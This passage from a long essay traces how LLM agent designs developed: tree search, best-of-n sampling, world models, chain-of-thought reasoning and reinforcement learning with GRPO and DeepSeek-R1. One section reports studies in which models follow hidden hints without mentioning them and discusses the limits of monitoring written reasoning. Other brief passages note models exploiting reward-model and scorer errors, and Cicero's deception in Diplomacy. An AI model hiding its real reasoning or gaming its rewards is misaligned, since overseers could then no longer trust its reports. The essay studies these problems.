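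LATS, a system by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the tree and the selection rule, but it carries out each action and reads the actual result instead of having the model imagine it. The model scores the new situation, and the program combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the program adds it to the prompt for later attempts. The program can usually return to an earlier point just by restoring the earlier text.

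On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia pages, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly with ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The best of 250 separate ReAct attempts reached 42%. LATS reached 63% with 50 trajectories and five candidate actions at each step. Without the model's own scores it reached 37%, so the tree was of little use without a good way to judge its branches. The test was also easier than most real use, because the system received feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again if it was wrong. That feedback isn't available for most questions that people ask.

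The result was more modest on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where LATS bought a fully suitable product in 38% of cases, compared with 28% for one ReAct attempt and 32% for the best of 30. A model fine-tuned for the task reached 45%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LATS uses more computation than a simple loop and needs an environment that allows the agent to go back. Gao's agent could return to a search page, but it might not be able to get the $100 back after spending it.

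### Why tree search failed at DeepSeek

The best-known negative result comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which tried to train a model with tree search, following AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that mastered Go and other board games. DeepSeek then settled on reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for correct final answers, to teach the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to reason.

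In this attempt, the model divided its answers into marked steps, and a second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. Monte Carlo tree search used these estimates to find solutions. DeepSeek then trained both networks on the solutions and planned to repeat the cycle, starting each round from better networks.

DeepSeek's tree search ran into two problems. First, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every point in a text, whereas a chess position offers a few dozen legal moves. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, but the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally best. Second, the search relied on a value model to guide every step, so that model's errors affected everything the search produced, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one to judge unfinished reasoning. AlphaGo had improved because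 its value model got better from round to round, but DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that with text.

DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the result. In general reasoning, it is hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins, and harder to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. This is the overestimation problem again, because training towards a high score favours whatever the scorer overrates.

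DeepSeek published no scores for either attempt and warned that its failures didn't show that the methods can't work. It also found that tree search could improve answers after training, if a good value model was already available. The results are therefore mainly evidence against using search to train a reasoning model, and they come from one laboratory. But the method that did work produced a model that does some of what search would do, trying an approach, detecting an error and going back within one long text.

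### Many attempts and a way to choose

Best-of-*n* sampling is a simpler kind of search, without a tree. A program runs the model *n* times on the same problem and selects one of the results. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten attempts with a 20% chance each, that is about 89%.

Real attempts share the weaknesses of the model that makes them. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, averaged over single attempts. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 27 of the 30 (90.0%) at least once and failed the other three every time. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would almost certainly have solved them all within 64 attempts.

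The system also needs a way to pick the right answer. Taking the most common of R1's 64 answers gave 86.7%, close to the 90.0% that a perfect selector could have achieved. The same vote raised GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. For code, a test suite can select the answer. Long essays and business plans usually need a learned judge, and picking the candidate that the judge scores highest brings back the bias towards overrated candidates.

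### Where tree search survives

Formal proof remains the strongest case for a separate search program. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which is silver-medal standard. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Aristotle* (2025) presents a similar system for Lean, a language for checkable proofs. It runs Monte Carlo tree search over proof steps, using one model both to propose the steps and to estimate their value. For larger tasks, an outer reasoning process can call this search.

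Search has competition even in formal theorem proving. *CombiBench* (2025), a set of combinatorics problems, divides recent provers into those that search one step at a time and those that write a whole proof at once. Kimina-Prover, one of the latter, learned to do so through reinforcement learning. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compared a long-running system of agents with Aristotle, a search-based system, at translating two research papers into Lean. Aristotle worked for more than 40 hours on one paper and more than 24 on the other, and left gaps in both. LeanMarathon completed both, with 8,513 lines of proof for the first. The result shows that agents which write, check and revise can finish proofs that a search-based system left incomplete. It doesn't show that search is obsolete, because the comparison covered only two papers and an earlier version of LeanMarathon's scaffold had stalled with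 26 gaps.

### The new case for imagined outcomes

Interest in learned world models for agents grew in 2026, mostly for actions that are slow, costly or hard to undo. *Seer* (2026) is for research agents that look things up with tools. For each candidate tool call, a simulator predicts the response, and a trained evaluator compares the predictions before the agent makes a real call. Seer predicts single responses, not the whole web. *Lookahead-R* (2026) is narrower still and predicts only whether a tool call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be.

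Experiments in AI research are another natural use, because running one can take many more resources than predicting its result. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model uses records of past experiments to predict how new proposals will turn out. The system then runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds the real results to the records. This is a sensible way to address overestimation, because it tests the predictions most likely to be inflated. *Mind-Studio* (2026) instead writes the world model as a program and checks the program's predictions against a real video game, pixel by pixel.

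*GATS* (2026) reports the strongest results for explicit search. It combines tree search with a layered world model and makes no language model calls while planning. On tasks with branches and dead ends, GATS succeeded every time, compared with 92% for LATS and 64% for ReAct. In a harder set of 12 scenarios, some with irreversible decisions, it again scored 100%, while LATS scored 88.9% and ReAct 23.9%. These results show that search can be highly effective with a reliable model of the task. Its developers leave to future work the question of whether GATS would do as well on real online services, where an agent sees only part of the situation.

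Access to an accurate simulator doesn't always improve an agent's performance. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that can process images a perfect simulator for games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulator was a copy of the environment where agents could try actions without consequences. With it, average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed level for one. GPT-5 went from 47% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every task, fell from 35% to 27%. Performance dropped further when Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory. Agents often simulated a single guess to confirm it, or kept planning without making progress.

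Gao's program would decide what to simulate, spread the rollouts over several options and average the results. Qian and colleagues left these decisions to the model, so their result supports using a separate search program as much as it counts against simulation. Other researchers want to train the missing skill into the model. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) argues that simulating detailed feedback token by token takes too much computation, and trains agents to anticipate consequences in a more abstract form. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains one model both to act and to predict what it will observe. If this works well, the agent's weights will contain the world model that the planner needs.

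### Why agents act instead

Most agents work on computers, where trying an action often takes as little effort as predicting its result. A coding agent can test an edit within seconds, and without any prediction error, in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system). If the edit fails, the error message may contain information that no imagined rollout would have produced.

Observation also stops prediction errors from accumulating. An agent that reads the result of each action bases its next decision on what happened, so it never needs to predict a whole sequence correctly. Gao's agent would also have observed the world between actions, but it would have imagined hundreds of futures before each one. Later agents mostly left out that step.

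The usual agent loop, as Anthropic and OpenAI describe it for their coding agents, has no search tree and no separate value estimate. Gao's planner is **bypassed** in such agents because real trial and error replaces his imagined rollouts. Comparing alternatives and backing out of bad ones is partly **absorbed** into the written reasoning of trained models. Tree search is **kept** in some formal provers, where a checker supplies the perfect predictions that Gao hoped to approximate with a language model. A dependable general world model for actions that an agent can't try safely, such as spending somebody's money, is **not yet built**.

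## Reasoning written out in text

Gao's nine-part design doesn't include written reasoning, but Reynolds and McDonell recommended that a model reason in writing before it answers. Kokotajlo's notes-to-self serve a similar purpose. The argument for both ideas is that a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token.

### Why intermediate steps help

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network that sends every token through a fixed stack of layers, 96 in its case. Producing one token takes one forward pass, or one trip up the stack. The pass goes through the same number of layers whether the next token completes "2 + 2 =" or a page of algebra. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current and earlier tokens, but no layer can send a result back down. If each operation in a calculation depends on the one before, the whole chain has to fit into fewer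 than 96 layers in practice, because the network also needs layers to process the problem and form the answer.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more sequential computation than its layers allow in a single pass. Each token the model writes enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so a result from the top layer can be processed by the whole stack again. With *L* layers and *T* written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from *L* layers to *L*(*T* + 1). GPT-3 has 96 layers, so thirty written tokens would give it a chain of 96 × 31 = 2,976 layers. A model uses only a small part of that chain, but sums with several steps don't need much of it.

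### EleutherAI's arithmetic experiment

EleutherAI, a research collective that Gao helped found, measured the effect on GPT-3 in a blog post, probably from October 2021. The post was meant as early evidence on whether factored cognition, Ought's idea of solving a problem in small pieces, could work with a real language model. Arithmetic was a good test because a program can generate endless problems and GPT-3 was bad at them.

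One expression from EleutherAI's prompts is (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Someone working from the inside out would write:

1. 1 − 3 = −2, which leaves (9 + −2 × 7) × 6
2. −2 × 7 = −14, which leaves (9 + −14) × 6
3. 9 + −14 = −5, which leaves −5 × 6
4. −5 × 6 = −30

Each line takes one easy operation and some copying. A model that answers directly has no such lines to work from, so it has to work out in a single pass that the bracket is negative just to start its answer with a minus sign.

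EleutherAI compared three conditions, each with ten solved examples in the prompt. In the multistep condition, the examples showed every intermediate expression, and GPT-3 could write up to 256 tokens of its own. In the direct condition, the examples showed only problems and answers. The padded condition added blank tokens before the equals sign to the direct format, making the text as long as a multistep solution.

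| Depth | Multistep | Direct | Direct with padding | Malformed multistep answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% | 46.25% |

Writing out the steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and almost eleven times as accurate at depth 3. The direct scores might have been somewhat higher with more examples. The GPT-3 paper reported 21.3% with 100 examples on a similar but slightly easier task, which is still less than a third of the multistep score.

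The padded condition is the most informative part of the experiment. Blank tokens gave GPT-3 as many forward passes as a written solution would, but accuracy was slightly lower than without them at every depth. More passes alone didn't help, because a blank carries no intermediate result back to the network's first layer. However, GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use blanks, so the result doesn't rule out that a network trained to use them could benefit.

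Multistep accuracy also fell faster than simple compounding would predict. If GPT-3 had kept the same 66.35% chance of success at each level of nesting, it would have scored 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. The individual steps evidently got harder, since a deeper expression leaves more to copy correctly on each line. GPT-3 often lost a bracket or wrote the wrong number of steps, and at depth 3 nearly half of its solutions had one of these errors.

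EleutherAI then tried MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-3 scored 21.81% without examples, 20.77% with five examples and a single step, and 22.48% with five examples and two steps, so writing out the reasoning barely helped. EleutherAI suspected noise in the data, but also pointed to gaps in the dataset's worked solutions, which often used a relation such as distance = speed × time without stating it. A model that imitates such a solution still has to do the hardest step in a single pass. The benefit of writing out the reasoning therefore depends on whether each written step is small enough for the model to do in one pass.

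### From a users' trick to a standard method

GPT-3's users had found the technique more than a year earlier. The journalist Alex Reisner, writing in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, traced it to gamers on the message board 4chan who came across it in 2020. Another early user reported that having GPT-3 add an internal monologue in parentheses helped. Reisner argues that the AI industry's "reasoning" merely copies the gamers' trick. His account of where the prompts came from is fair, but it leaves out the later training, which made the technique work much better.

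In November 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, which trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, such a model can write that 9 + 7 is 16, note the 6 and the carried 1, and then add the tens to reach 86. They reported large improvements on tasks ranging from long addition to running arbitrary computer programs, and found that models could also do such calculations from a few examples in the prompt. EleutherAI had relied on examples alone, so the scratchpad work added evidence that training could also teach a model to write out its steps.

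The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, announced its Visible Thoughts Project in the same month. MIRI wanted people to write long text adventures that included the narrator's thoughts at each step, as training data for a model that would produce such thoughts itself. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces and a further $1 million to anyone who could produce the data at scale. The aim was to make models easier to understand, not to improve their performance. MIRI hoped people could read why a model trained this way did what it did.

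The technique got its usual name in January 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published their paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which put worked solutions into the prompt much as EleutherAI had. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues dropped the worked solutions and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, according to their abstract as quoted in the forum post *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need*. This result isn't directly comparable with the one on MathQA, which is a different test. Still, Kojima and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and the contrast fits the idea that the model had become able to work through the steps.

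### Kokotajlo's forecast about notes-to-self

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo compared a forward pass to a snap judgment that draws on a lot of experience but involves no reasoning. Notes-to-self are meant to make up for the missing reasoning, but in his version of 2024 they still tend to drift into gibberish after fine-tuning, and for most tasks nobody can get the models to do an acceptable job every time. Kokotajlo told Asterisk in 2026 that his notes-to-self were "basically chain of thought", and his original description supports that reading.

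This was a reasonable extrapolation when he wrote it in August 2021. EleutherAI's malformed solutions, published soon afterwards, show the same weakness on a small scale. His description also fits the prompted models of 2023 fairly well. GPT-4 could reason through most school mathematics problems, but it failed nearly all of its single attempts at the Game of 24, and Sinha and colleagues found that models that didn't reason before each answer were more likely to make mistakes after earlier ones.

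The forecast stopped matching events in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. It belonged to a new class of reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. DeepSeek-R1, released four months later, far outscored GPT-4o, which lacked such training, in competition mathematics. Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier mistakes didn't throw off the reasoning models they tested. Kokotajlo was therefore right about the first two thirds of 2024, but wrong that fine-tuning would fail to fix the problem. In his story, developers turn to longer thinking in 2025, only a few months later than they actually did.

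At the start of 2025, most models reasoned step by step only when a user asked them to, but by the end of the year most new large models did so by default, according to the newsletter article *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts this achievement with continuing doubts about what such reasoning is.

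The prediction of gibberish is harder to grade, because high accuracy doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without any example solutions, reached good answers but mixed languages and was often hard to read. Kokotajlo had imagined strange text as a sign that the model had lost track of its reasoning. He didn't foresee that it could accompany successful reasoning, as it did in R1-Zero. This combination is a problem for anyone who hoped to supervise a model by reading its notes.

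### Whether the text reflects the computation

Part of the appeal of written reasoning from the beginning was the hope that people could check it. Ought wanted language models to reason explicitly for this reason. Its 2022 guide to factored cognition distinguished process-based systems, where people supervise each step of the reasoning, from outcome-based systems, where training uses only the final result. Checking the text works only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that led to the answer.

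A model's written reasoning often leaves out something important. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put an answer in the prompt, such as a trigonometry problem with the remark "the answer is 4". The models usually gave the suggested answer, though they would often have chosen a different one without the hint, and wrote a justification that read like ordinary working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The review also describes silent corrections, where a model makes an error in its written steps but still gives the right answer, which means part of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

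A model can, however, copy a hint in one forward pass without writing anything down. The evaluation organisation METR found that written reasoning is informative when the thinking is too complex for a single pass, according to a one-sentence summary on the blog skunnavakkam. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies for a similar conclusion, that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. This is what one would expect from the argument about layers, because an intermediate result that has to pass through the text must appear there in some form.

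Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by tampering with the reasoning. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. In an arithmetic problem, they might turn a 2 into a 7. In a multiple-choice question, they might insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined it. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, produced 21,238 such continuations:

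| Problems | Accuracy before tampering | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the problems were for the model, the more its answer depended on what it had written. The three rows aren't quite comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others, so they also ran the missing combinations. Altering statements in school mathematics led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases, while altering numbers in a set of harder arithmetic problems did so in 64.5%. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the kind of alteration. Even among exam questions with the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a category called global facts.

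How a model recovers from a bad step is less certain. It sometimes points out the mistake and sometimes carries on silently, as if the step weren't there. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, and it labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of recoveries as silent, depending on the wording of its instructions. The figures for wrong answers didn't change with the wording, and two human annotators agreed on all 500 sampled cases when they only had to say whether the error had carried through.

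A small model trained on reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed the planted errors less often. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek trained this model to imitate the outputs of the larger R1 and didn't apply reinforcement learning to it directly. This helps an agent because a model that notices a bad step can recover from it. It also means a person reading the step can't assume the answer follows from it.

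Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring written reasoning. They conclude that on easy tasks the text has little influence on the answer, and on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can step in. The claim about hard tasks seems too strong. An agent's scaffold can hold back a tool call until something has checked the reasoning behind it, and on hard tasks the reasoning is worth checking because the answer depends on it. The experiment also covers only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If difficulty is relative to the model, more tasks will be easy for a stronger model, and its written reasoning may reveal less about how it does them.

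Long reasoning texts can also contain much that the answer doesn't need. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. In a study that Weiyan Shi worked on, removing half of the reasoning steps from math solutions barely reduced accuracy, according to an excerpt posted by the link blog skybrian. Some of those steps may have been useful checks on problems that turned out not to need them, but a reader of the full text can't easily tell which steps the answer depended on.

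Training does little to encourage models to be more open about their reasoning. Reasoning models are rewarded for a correct final answer whether or not the text explains it, so they fall on the outcome-based side of Ought's distinction. Pavel Izmailov, a professor at NYU Tandon who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current methods encourage faithful reasoning, telling Quanta that "the chances are not very high", according to the school. Some early evidence supported Ought's alternative. In 2023, the Anthropic paper *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* found that splitting a question into parts and answering them separately produced more faithful reasoning than one continuous chain, while still performing well. Laboratories nevertheless built their reasoning models around a single long chain.

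Written reasoning as an aid to performance has been **absorbed** into the models. The worked examples and special prompts that once produced it are now mostly unnecessary, and OpenAI advises against asking its reasoning models to think step by step, because they already do. Models still write out their reasoning, since the network needs somewhere to put intermediate results. MIRI's plan to teach models to think using a collection of thoughts written by people was **bypassed**, because rewarding correct answers produced long reasoning without one. Ought and MIRI most wanted reasoning that a supervisor could trust as a full account of how a model reached its answer, and this is **not yet built**.

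## Reinforcement learning on tasks

Much of the strength of reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning, and Kokotajlo was the only blueprint writer who made it central to a language model agent. In *What 2026 looks like*, he wanted to combine pretrained language models, which had a broad understanding of the world but pursued no goals, with game-playing programs, which pursued a goal very well but had no information about anything outside their game.

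In his story, developers in 2025 train a system on Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate in private before they move. A giant pretrained model is one of the system's many learned parts. The system plays against many people as well as other AIs so that it doesn't adapt only to the AIs, and the developers' website attracts a million gamers. In 2026, bigger models train on more games, and useful assistants follow.

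Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models* includes nothing like reinforcement learning on tasks. His agent relies on prompts and a search program, with fine-tuning only as a fallback.

### Rewards that a program can check

Laboratories did turn to reinforcement learning, but they trained models on mathematics, code and web research instead of games. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program scores the model's output, for example by checking it against a known answer or running tests. For web research, this method requires questions whose answers are hard to find but short enough to check automatically.

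The need for an automatic check limits what the method can teach. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 maths questions among its training data, along with programming problems, bug fixes, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO drops this network and instead has the model attempt the same problem several times, then compares the finished attempts.

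Judging unfinished reasoning is hard, as DeepSeek had found with tree search, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Still, in DeepSeek's comparison on a set of maths problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, though it did much worse with a common default setting. GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less memory and tuning.

### Eight attempts, two successes

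GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, a number that says how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ),

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *n* is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct.

1. The checking program gives the two correct attempts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.
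2. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
3. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
4. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73.
5. Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Training then makes the two successful texts more probable and the six failures less probable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the case where every reward is either 0 or 1. The advantage then depends only on the share *p* of attempts that succeed. It is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a success and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a failure.

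| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure among the attempts at a problem has a large effect on training. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than other methods, because each attempt is compared only with the others in its group.

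The advantage feeds into an update with a brake on it. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a successful attempt stops contributing once it has become 20% more probable, so one lucky group can't change the model too much. The version that DeepSeek used also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

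Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Over many groups, the effects on text that appears equally often in successes and failures roughly cancel out, while habits that make success more likely are reinforced. Checking an answer is one such habit, which helps explain how a model can learn to check its work without a specific reward for checking.

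The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, 16 independent attempts will include at least one success about 93% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, that figure falls to 0.16%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. This is a good reason why applying the method to GPT-3 would not have produced a capable agent. Pretraining first had to produce a model that was already right some of the time.

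### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such rewards could improve a model without worked examples. The model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion weights and had been trained only to predict text. Laboratories usually fine-tune such a model on good answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

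The model was prompted to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It received one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for keeping to the format. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer during training and included more checking and alternative approaches. Some of the improvement depended on allowing longer solutions. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

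At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model was developing problem-solving strategies by itself. Nobody rewarded those strategies directly, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, and some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may mostly have picked out and strengthened habits that the base model already had.

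R1-Zero was much less impressive outside the subjects it had trained on. To make a more useful model, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a more readable style, and used them as starting examples for R1. An early version of R1, with these examples but before reinforcement learning, scored 59.0% on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning took it to 74.0%. After further fine-tuning and a second round, the final scores compared with R1-Zero's as follows:

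| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming contest rating | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bugs in real software | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, answers to general requests | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The biggest differences are in following instructions and answering general requests, where R1-Zero had learned little from its rewards. For these requests, DeepSeek used reward models, networks trained to predict which answer people would prefer. Drexler's 2019 design included similar models, which predict what people would approve of. DeepSeek used its reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round, because with longer training R1 risked learning to exploit their mistakes. AlpacaEval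 also uses a model as its judge, so part of R1's gain there may come from learning to produce answers that such judges rate highly.

### From solving problems to using tools

R1 was not yet an agent. It couldn't use a calculator or a search engine, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long. Guo and colleagues expected the gap in tool use to close quickly, because a training environment with tools isn't hard to build.

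GRPO needs little change to train agents on tasks. Each attempt is a complete run of the agent loop, including tool calls and their results, and a program scores the outcome. If an agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests, every command in those two runs gets an advantage of 1.73. Training normally ignores the tool results because the model didn't write them.

OpenAI's WebGPT learned to browse in 2021, partly from human ratings. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained deep research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, by end-to-end reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks. In May 2025 it released codex-1, a version of its reasoning model o3, and said that reinforcement learning on real coding tasks had taught the model to run tests repeatedly until they passed. The two 2025 announcements confirm the general method but omit most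 of what another laboratory would need to reproduce it.

Academic work and open models provide some of the details. *DeepDiver* (2025) used GRPO to train a model that searches the open web. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applied it to mathematical reasoning with tool calls, using a rule-based check on each run and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes SWE-RL, which scored a model's bug fixes by comparing their text with fixes written by human programmers. The trained model solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. Comparing text is much quicker than running a project's tests, but it can give a low score to a working fix that differs from the human one.

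Kokotajlo correctly predicted that reinforcement learning would turn pretrained models into agents, and his date of 2025 was very accurate. The architecture was simpler than he expected. The system he imagined had many learned components that trained together, whereas the published recipes mostly train one language model and use an ordinary program to run its tools.

### What happened with Diplomacy and other games

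Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than AI does in Kokotajlo's story. Meta reported that across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero didn't lead to general assistants, perhaps because its ability to pursue goals was in a planner that worked only for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes Cicero as a language model with 2.7 billion weights combined with strategic planning algorithms, and says that it needed specialised components and extensive training on human games. The planner chose the moves and the language model wrote messages to go with them. Kokotajlo had imagined reinforcement learning on the entire system, which might have taught the language model itself to pursue goals.

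Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much conversation contributed to Cicero's success. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but had trouble with deception and persuasion, and the researchers concluded that it won through strategy. In a later comment on his forecast, Kokotajlo wrote that Diplomacy had happened sooner than he expected but "in a less generalizeable way". He also told Asterisk that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because its opponents didn't know it was an AI. As he remembered it, Meta had worried that people who knew would talk Cicero into giving up its position.

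By 2026 he thought games had been the wrong guess altogether. He told Asterisk that he had thought "too simplistically" about merging game-playing AI with language models. Laboratories instead built environments around mathematics, coding and web research. He also blamed himself for not working out the costs. Most video games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process an enormous number of visual tokens. If one screenshot takes 1,000 tokens, processing one every second uses 3.6 million tokens per hour. A company would earn little from the result, because few customers would pay much more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft with them.

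This explanation works for video games but not for Diplomacy, which has a simple board and plenty of time between moves. A better explanation for Diplomacy is that it is awkward to train on. A game takes hours with human players, and the result depends on what six other players do, so a win is weak evidence that any particular decision was good. A maths problem stays the same for all 16 attempts, and no other player affects the result. Coding tasks also train a skill that customers already pay for.

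General-purpose models eventually got better at games. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The blog had predicted in January that by the end of the year an AI would probably match an average ten-year-old at such a game, using a general-purpose scaffold and without extra training for the game. It counts this as achieved. A harder target, matching a top player with 50 hours of practice at the card game Slay the Spire 2, still looked out of reach in August. Agents with a game-specific scaffold won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

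In Kokotajlo's story, training on games produces capable assistants. In reality, models became capable assistants first and finished a children's game later.

### The 2023 argument over scaffolds and training

In 2023, it was unclear whether reinforcement learning would matter so much for agents. Programs such as Auto-GPT had run GPT-4 in a loop with tools and memory, but the results were disappointing, and researchers disagreed about how to do better. Some proposed improving this scaffold, while others proposed training the model end to end by rewarding it for completing whole tasks.

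Paul Christiano, whose ideas Ought had developed, expected progress to come mainly from models that imitate human steps of thought and combine them. He pointed out that models did much better when they could reason in writing, and that they had apparently learned this by copying people rather than through reinforcement learning. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task into parts, each hidden from the others, would eventually help about as much as chain of thought.

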